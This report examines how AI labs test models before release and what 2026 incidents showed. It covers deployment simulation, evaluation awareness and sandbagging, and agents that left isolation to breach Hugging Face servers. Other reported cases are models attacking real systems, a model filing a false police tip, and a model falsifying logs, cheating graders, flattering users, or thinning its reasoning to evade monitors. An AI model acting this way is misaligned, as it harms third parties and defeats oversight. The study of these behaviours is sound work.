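Adoption also spread very little beyond the companies that already had a framework. Of the nine companies in the July 2026 index, the five with a published framework already had one at the end of 2025. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, still had none. The lack of a framework matters more for models with public weights, which several of these four release, because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

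## Whether test results predict behaviour after release

Adoption figures show which labs ran a check, but not whether the results matched what their models did after release. To find out, a lab can use its test results to forecast a model's behaviour before release, then measure the same behaviour with real users. OpenAI has tried this with several of its models.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives several reasons why ordinary tests predict behaviour after release poorly. Testers can't think of every situation in which a new model might misbehave. They also pick prompts that are likely to cause trouble, so a 5% failure rate in a test doesn't mean that users will see failures 5% of the time. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

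### Replaying real conversations

The researchers' alternative, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. AI graders with fixed instructions count how often each known misbehaviour occurs. The result is the forecast for the new model.
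5. After the release, the same graders examine the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers removed identifying details and left out conversations from business customers and developers using the API, as well as any with an attached file. They tracked 20 behaviours, eleven of which involved harmful content, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it.

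The researchers publicly filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in public use. The team didn't look at the outcomes until the next day, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

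The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses Challenging Prompts in its system cards and launch decisions. The set covers nine of the harmful-content behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate of the behaviour among users changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these 13 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Only four of the 13 come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four, and Challenging Prompts in two. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance.

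Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. None of the four models produced any in the test, so the test predicted no change each time. In answers to users, the rate was 0.1 per 100,000 with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the median error is a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some much worse:

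| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 answers) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
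| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best on the first row, misreporting of tools, which more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

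The simulation's forecasts were slightly worse on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual outcome. If the forecast rate is p and graders find K cases in N answers, the score is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)], and lower is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but two large errors, on false statements of fact and calculator hacking, worsened its average by more than the forecast on tools improved it. It scored better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the nine that changed less.

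A lab mostly needs warning of large changes, so the simulation is more useful than its average score suggests. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot, so the lab has to decide whether to believe each sharp change the simulation predicts. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a sharp change in the wrong direction.

The simulation's advantage over the hard prompts is also less certain than the 12 out of 13 suggests. For GPT-5.4, the simulation at first seemed to predict rates better than the hard prompts did for eight of nine behaviours. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in their calculation of the hard prompts' forecasts. Correcting it reduced the eight behaviours to six, and they say this result should no longer count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

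### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. The users' messages were the same, so any remaining difference came from the simulation. They also compared these simulated answers with the ones GPT-5.4 gave in GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of the change in conversations.

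The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from that used to serve the public, and say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging because engineers can improve software, but they can't control what users will ask. New forecasts are still needed to confirm that the fix works.

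For a typical behaviour, the rate also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts its instructions to a model after release, and people use ChatGPT differently at different times of year. Sampling only the most recent conversations should help with gradual drift. It won't help much if a new model has abilities or tools that give people new uses for it, because old conversations are poor evidence about those uses. OpenAI learned of several failures in its model for long tasks only when staff began to use it.

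The forecast and the later measurement also depend on the same AI graders. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would add ten false cases per 100,000, which is more than the whole measured rate for extremist or self-harm content. Because this error would affect both the forecast and the measurement, the two could agree closely and both be wrong. The researchers had checked the graders in earlier work but acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. To identify deception, the graders rely on the model's chain of thought as evidence of what it intended.

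Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files, websites and other systems that change. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A judge model then tried to tell the simulated work from the original. At first it mistook the simulation for real work only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the simulating model could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of online services.

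Outside reviewers rarely have access to a company's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the study with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts still identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use this method to detect a large difference between two companies' models, but not to check a company's claim about a small one.

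### What a clean result can rule out

Replaying conversations works for behaviour common enough to count. For rare behaviour, a tester may see no failures and then has to work out how high the true rate could still be.

If a model fails with probability p on each answer, the chance of no failures in n independent answers is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). After n answers without a failure, a tester can therefore conclude only that the true failure rate is below 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

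A model that never fails in 100,000 test answers could still have a true failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, it would fail about 3,000 times in 100 million answers. To show that failures happen less than once in ten million answers, a lab would need 30 million answers without a failure. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

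The rule of three also applies to good results in system cards. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra, none of the model's actions fell into the worst category, actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. The true rate could still be as high as one such action in about 18,000 tasks. Large companies run that many tasks quickly, and a single action of this kind could matter a great deal.

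The search for new kinds of misbehaviour also could not rule out rare ones. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new behaviour if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They found none, which on their assumptions rules out new behaviours more common than about 3 in 100,000. They also found that an audit of simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only important new misbehaviour they knew of in the period, so this result is weak evidence that the audit would catch others.

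Testers can do better by sampling the situations where a disaster is most likely. Suppose a certain failure can happen only when an agent has an administrator's password, which it has in one task in 1,000. If testers saw no failures in 100,000 such tasks, they could put the failure rate at no more than 3 in 100,000 among those tasks, and no more than 3 in 100 million among all tasks. The researchers suggest developing this approach. However, it requires testers to know which situations are dangerous, and the calculation would miss a failure that could also happen in other situations.

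All these figures depend on the sample resembling future use. Attackers choose their messages deliberately and can reuse any trick that works. Sampling ordinary use therefore can't replace red teaming or tests of dangerous abilities, and Williams and colleagues don't propose that it should.

### When a model recognises a test

A large sample doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested. Researchers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways, which can give very different results. Williams and colleagues tried three measures on GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model a finished transcript and asked whether it came from a test. They had a monitor search the model's chain of thought for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also counted instances of metagaming, which is reasoning about grading and monitoring.

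| Material | A copy of the model judged it a test | The model wrote that it was in an alignment test | The model reasoned about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

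When asked, GPT-5.2 could recognise almost every conventional test, but it usually didn't mention this while working. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It was no more likely to judge replayed conversations to be tests than real ones, which is one of the strongest arguments for deployment simulation.

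None of these measures shows whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and still act as it would have otherwise. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

### Better behaviour and more awareness

In a joint study, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce scheming with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it acts. The training cut deceptive behaviour in models such as o3 from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced scheming. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

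After the training, o3 expressed awareness of being tested in 4.5% of cases, up from 2.3%, according to Longterm Wiki, a reference site. If these figures cover the same tests as the figures on deception, the increase can explain only a small part of the fall in deception. Even if every newly aware case would otherwise have ended in deception, that would account for 2.2 percentage points of a fall of almost 13. The rest came either from the training working as intended or from awareness that the model didn't express. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because GPT-5.2 easily recognised tests without mentioning it.

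Awareness of being tested can also grow without any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning that was meant only to improve its abilities. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model said it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had never trained on such tests. In one test, reasoning about oversight became steadily more common while the model's reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't simply writing more. A likely explanation is that thinking about how a task will be scored helps a model score well, so reinforcement learning rewards the habit. If so, labs should expect more of it as they do more of this training.

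Greater awareness of being tested didn't always improve behaviour. In one test, o3 privately filled in a survey about which powers it would like, then had to give a copy to a safety board. The model thought increasingly about hidden checks as training went on, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the start. Sometimes it misjudged what the test rewarded.

Another test gave the model a goal and a reason to falsify a log. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of cases, and metagaming, in which the model reasons about the examiner, fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the examiner. OpenAI said it was still working to distinguish between these explanations.

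### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Interpretability methods allow a more direct experiment. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a model's internal activity. Researchers can look for a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations, then weaken it while the model repeats an alignment test. If the model behaves worse than before, its earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

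Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6, and the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the results from the system card. Weakening one such direction made the model mention testing less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour, to a rate above the normal rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but below that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. An earlier experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had a similar outcome. Longterm Wiki reports that suppressing certain internal features reduced the rate at which the model mentioned being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

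Anthropic weakened random directions in the model's internal activity to check whether any tampering makes a model worse at everything, including behaving well. This had much smaller effects, so general damage is an unlikely explanation, although weakening a random direction may harm a model's thinking less than weakening a meaningful one. People in the forum thread also worried that a model might notice the tampering and take it as a sign of a test.

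Suppression is also incomplete. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, a tool for reading the model's internal activity found a lot of unspoken awareness of being tested, and still found a fair amount after suppression. The tool may overstate this awareness, because its readings might be based on the scenario, in which a fictional company presents a convenient opportunity for blackmail, rather than on the model's activity. If the readings are accurate, awareness has a larger effect than the experiment measured. The results support the limited conclusion that some of these models' good behaviour in tests depended on recognising the tests, and that without this recognition they behaved somewhat worse, but not disastrously.

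### The newest models

Several measures of test awareness rose during 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 spoke of being tested significantly more often than previous models. In September, Apollo Research found that Astra did so in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to Astra's system card. The figure for GPT-5.5 had been 27.7% at the high setting. Transformer, a publication on AI, pointed out that Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate may be higher. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI was acknowledging that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested.

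Apollo had three days to test Astra. In one task, which involved research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise one is then the measured rate divided by the share of cases in which it was unaware. If Astra had recognised this task half the time, the measured 0.17% would imply a rate of 0.34%, which is still very low. If it had recognised the task 99% of the time, mostly without saying so, the rate would be 17%. If models always said when they recognised a test, a 50% recognition rate would therefore do little harm to the evidence. The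 danger is that they recognise tests without saying so, because nobody can count those cases.

Awareness of testing has also begun to affect deployment simulation. In the replay of staff coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. A judge model picked the simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was good but no longer quite indistinguishable from the original work. OpenAI then removed every task in which either model had shown awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer in the full set, so awareness stated in the reasoning, at least, doesn't explain why Astra did better.

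Anthropic has moved towards measuring whether a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for not estimating whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair because, if awareness shaped a choice in about two-fifths of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, readers need to know what the model would have chosen otherwise.

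One small experiment suggests that a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Fable 5.2 could take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have reminded the model to behave well without changing its view of whether the task was real. Either way, a test that included the line would have underestimated how often Fable 5.2 took the shortcut without it by a factor of about five.

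Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only because it knew that nothing was real, the test overstates the danger. But other companies' models have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were simulated, so a model that attacks only when it thinks nothing is real can still be dangerous. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions in only 2 of 500 runs, and awareness alone doesn't easily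 explain that drop.

### When ability looks lower than it is

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual if the test measures alignment, or perform below its ability if the test measures dangerous abilities. METR planted false labels in some of GPT-5's tasks to suggest what kind of test it was in. The forum thread quotes METR's finding that GPT-5 refused more often when the label mentioned dangerous hacking abilities, and that its final answers rarely mentioned the label's influence. Even if such refusals are meant to prevent harm, they make the score understate the model's ability. If a model can solve 60% of a set of problems but refuses 40% of them regardless of difficulty, it will score 36%.

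Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is more worrying because the model hides it. OpenAI gave o3 a question-and-answer test in which the model learned that a high score would stop its deployment. The model took misaligned actions in 1.7% of samples late in capabilities training, and the released model, which had also had safety training, did so in 10.8%. OpenAI also ran a version of the test in which a low score would stop deployment. The model's reasoning about being tested increased over capabilities training when a high score would stop deployment, but not when a low score would. This suggests that the model was responding to the incentive rather than being generally confused about the test.

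These were artificial tests in which the model read about the consequences of a high score, so they don't show that o3 deliberately underperformed in the tests OpenAI used for its release decisions. But the results show that safety training can leave this behaviour in place or even strengthen it. Vetting the training data can't rule it out either, since harmful data passed safety screening in a stress test at Anthropic.

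Detection gets harder as models improve. A monitor that sees only actions can catch a model deleting a database, but a wrong answer looks much the same whether the model couldn't find the right one or chose not to give it. Testers therefore look in the chain of thought for signs of intent. According to OpenAI, Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought made it write disproportionately less, which occasionally let it escape notice.

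A model can also score too low because the testers didn't try hard enough. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of pulling off a difficult exploit on each attempt. Testers who let it try once will see it fail 95% of the time. An attacker who lets it try 50 times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, will succeed about 92% of the time if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92). Better instructions and tools can widen the gap further, so a low score means little unless the lab also reports how many attempts the model had and what help it got.

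Labs can partly distinguish weakness from sandbagging by asking a model the same questions twice, once with a warning that a high score will block its release and once with a warning that a low score will. A weak model should do equally badly both times. If the model scores higher when warned that a low score will block its release, the lower score understated its ability. Equal scores would be less informative, because a model that disbelieved both warnings could hold back each time.

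## What incidents and delayed releases show

Labs can measure how often common faults occur in ordinary use, but break-ins and halted training runs are too rare for that, so each has to be studied individually. It helps to know what the lab was testing, what the test showed, how staff responded and what happened next. In several cases from 2026, the testing caused the harm.

### A flattering model that did well in tests

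On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Within days, people posted examples of it praising terrible ideas and agreeing with whatever users said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launching it.

OpenAI explained in May that the update had done well on its standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions specifically measured flattery, and it trusted the good scores over the testers' impressions.

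The user trial probably made the mistake more likely. People often enjoy flattery, so the fault could improve the model's results in the trial. *The Unexpected Reason Behind GPT-4o's Sycophancy* lists the changes OpenAI promised, including training the model away from flattery, broader evaluations and testing with more users before launch. Testing with more users wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had again asked mainly which answers they liked. A direct test for flattery would have covered what the trial missed.

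### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several models could break into computer systems. It ran the test without the safeguards its customers would encounter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages and reached the internet. Some then looked for answers to their tasks on other companies' systems. They got into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

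OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that most of the activity came from a research model it had never planned to release. A check before public release would therefore have missed it.

The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and some took bigger risks as they spent more effort on a task. Their break-in didn't improve their scores. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

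The incident also casts doubt on OpenAI's test results on hacking ability. The GPT-5.6 models had failed to complete a full attack in those tests, yet one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in this real one. The comparison is loose, because the research model did most of the work and many agents shared their discoveries. But testing one agent at a time can miss what a group achieves by sharing its work.

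OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the activity:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents' messages. The staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it, tightened access and restarted the tests. The leaders handling the problem didn't know about the messages.

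Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause, almost eight weeks after its staff had first seen the behaviour.

People and tools at OpenAI had detected the activity, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood how serious it was. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had existed in June, it might have stopped the test, provided someone had given the alert the highest priority.

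OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the attack in detail but not the decisions in June and early July that allowed testing to continue.

### What Anthropic found when it looked back

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

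Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that ran the test environment. The models were also running without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

A spot check would probably have missed these incidents. A reviewer who read 5,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about an 80% chance of seeing none of the six ((1 − 5,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.805). Anthropic found them because another company's bad news prompted it to search all the runs.

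Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

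In a later assessment, Anthropic said its researchers had edited a record of Mythos 5's test to make it clearer that the situation was real. The model still took offensive actions, which made the innocent explanation harder to accept. The company called the models' actions misaligned, but said the models had kept to the exercise and never tried to hide what they did.

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. By the end of August it had built a filter that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, and that also ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before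 returning to their previous work.

### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions. In the best-known case, the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. On 18 July the model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

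Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not forbidden submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A person would probably understand that inventing evidence in a murder case is destructive, but the model either failed to identify the false tip as destructive or sent it despite the instruction.

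The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it to investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own records on 28 September. That was 72 days after the model sent it and 11 days before the public disclosure. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticized the delay.

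Anthropic's earlier searches hadn't been designed to find this kind of problem. The July search covered hacking tests, and the August search looked for escapes from closed test environments by models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and its task took place on live web pages. After finding the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

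This makes the tests safer but less realistic. A model that can't reach real websites may recognise a test more easily, and testers learn less about how it would behave on those sites. Capability tests also leave out the usual safeguards, so they can be more dangerous than ordinary use. A lab can reduce this danger with better isolation and constant monitoring, but the Hugging Face incident shows that monitoring also needs someone willing to stop the test.

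### Claude Opus 4 and its stronger protections

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 after testing, among other things, whether it could help people make biological weapons. The company hadn't established that the model was past the danger threshold, but it was no longer confident that the model was below it, so it launched the model with its ASL-3 filters and security controls.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude 4 You*, quotes Anthropic's notice and agrees with its logic, arguing that a lab that might soon need these protections already needs them. Waiting for certainty would have meant releasing a possibly dangerous model without them while the testers were still arguing about it. Anthropic's policy linked the test to the protections, and the company applied them when the result was unclear. This is good evidence that a check can change the terms of a release without stopping it.

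Staff had been worried about this danger before Opus 4. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of the safety team warned Amodei that the model could help create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released that model under its lower ASL-2 standard. Employees can therefore raise an alarm before a model formally triggers stronger protections, but this warning doesn't show that the lower standard was a mistake, because it wasn't a measurement of what the model could do.

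The harm that the Opus 4 protections prevented is much harder to estimate. Few people have both the desire and the means to make a biological weapon, so a year without an attack would be likely even with weaker filters. The bioweapon filters also did not cover Anthropic's outside workers for almost a year.

### What the labs paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed several kinds of work in the second half of 2026. These measures differed in length and in what had to happen before work could resume, though news reports sometimes treated them as a single pause.

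| Work affected | Length of the pause | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job, starting after the Hugging Face incident | New security controls for each job |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger test environments and wider monitoring |
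| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI: work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | From 7 August; many jobs still paused on 18 August | A move to better-protected environments |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Open-ended when announced on 30 November | Better filters against misuse |
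| Anthropic: full internal use of one frontier model | No length given | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Anthropic: initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

### OpenAI's slowdown

After new tests of Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. Because of those results, it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements the same day, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

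OpenAI was concerned that Astra might already have seen some of the material in ExploitBench, so it then built a new set of problems from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol. Under expert supervision, Astra also turned previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks. OpenAI had earlier been unable to rule out that Astra met the Critical level, but by 1 September it said that Astra did.

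But these tests don't explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI linked the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI would probably have paused some of that training even if Astra had done badly on every hacking test. The restrictions on Astra from 7 August are much better evidence that a test result changed a decision.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. It described the kinds of controls it had added, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring, but didn't publish a threshold that outsiders could use to judge whether the environment was safe enough. The company set the requirements and decided when it had met them. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

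Astra's safeguards were stronger than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested attempts to get past the models' refusals on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, before any separate filters. Some or all of this large improvement might have come from training methods that OpenAI would have used without a delay. Testing Astra at the start and end of the slowdown would show more directly how much the safeguards improved during that time.

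In September, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) wanted labs to pause "proactively" next time, before a loss of control. Anthropic explained its next delay with the same idea.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay applied to pretraining, the first stage, and that the company would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory in January. The delay was meant to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision.

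Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were, in Amodei's words, quoted by Johnson, "not yet at the standard" that more capable models required. Amodei gave no fixed length for this pause, although some news stories described the six-week delay as a release delay.

The release pause is stronger evidence than the training delay that a check affected a decision, because Anthropic held back products after examining a safeguard and finding it inadequate. Anthropic didn't attribute the training delay to a failed test, so it is more like a cautious change of plan. The delay may still do as much good, or more, since it gives staff time to prepare before the new model exists.

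Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had also already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves make the delay more credible than a promise to wait, because the people who would have built the next model are now working on the problems Anthropic says it wants to fix.

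Anthropic was also under pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months, some because they thought it was pushing the industry closer to AI that improves itself. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety concerns, spoke there. This pressure may have influenced the delay, though Amodei presented it as a way of holding the company to a higher standard.

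It is also unclear how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought the delay would do little damage, or may have been responding to something else, such as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. A one-day rise in the share price doesn't show how much revenue or research the company will lose.

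### Did the delays prevent harm?

When a lab delays a valuable product because of a test result, it shows that the test can affect its decisions. This matters because competition gives every lab a reason to interpret its own test results as reassuring. But a delay doesn't necessarily make a model safer. The result may have been a false alarm, or the lab may spend the extra time on the wrong problem and leave the danger in place.

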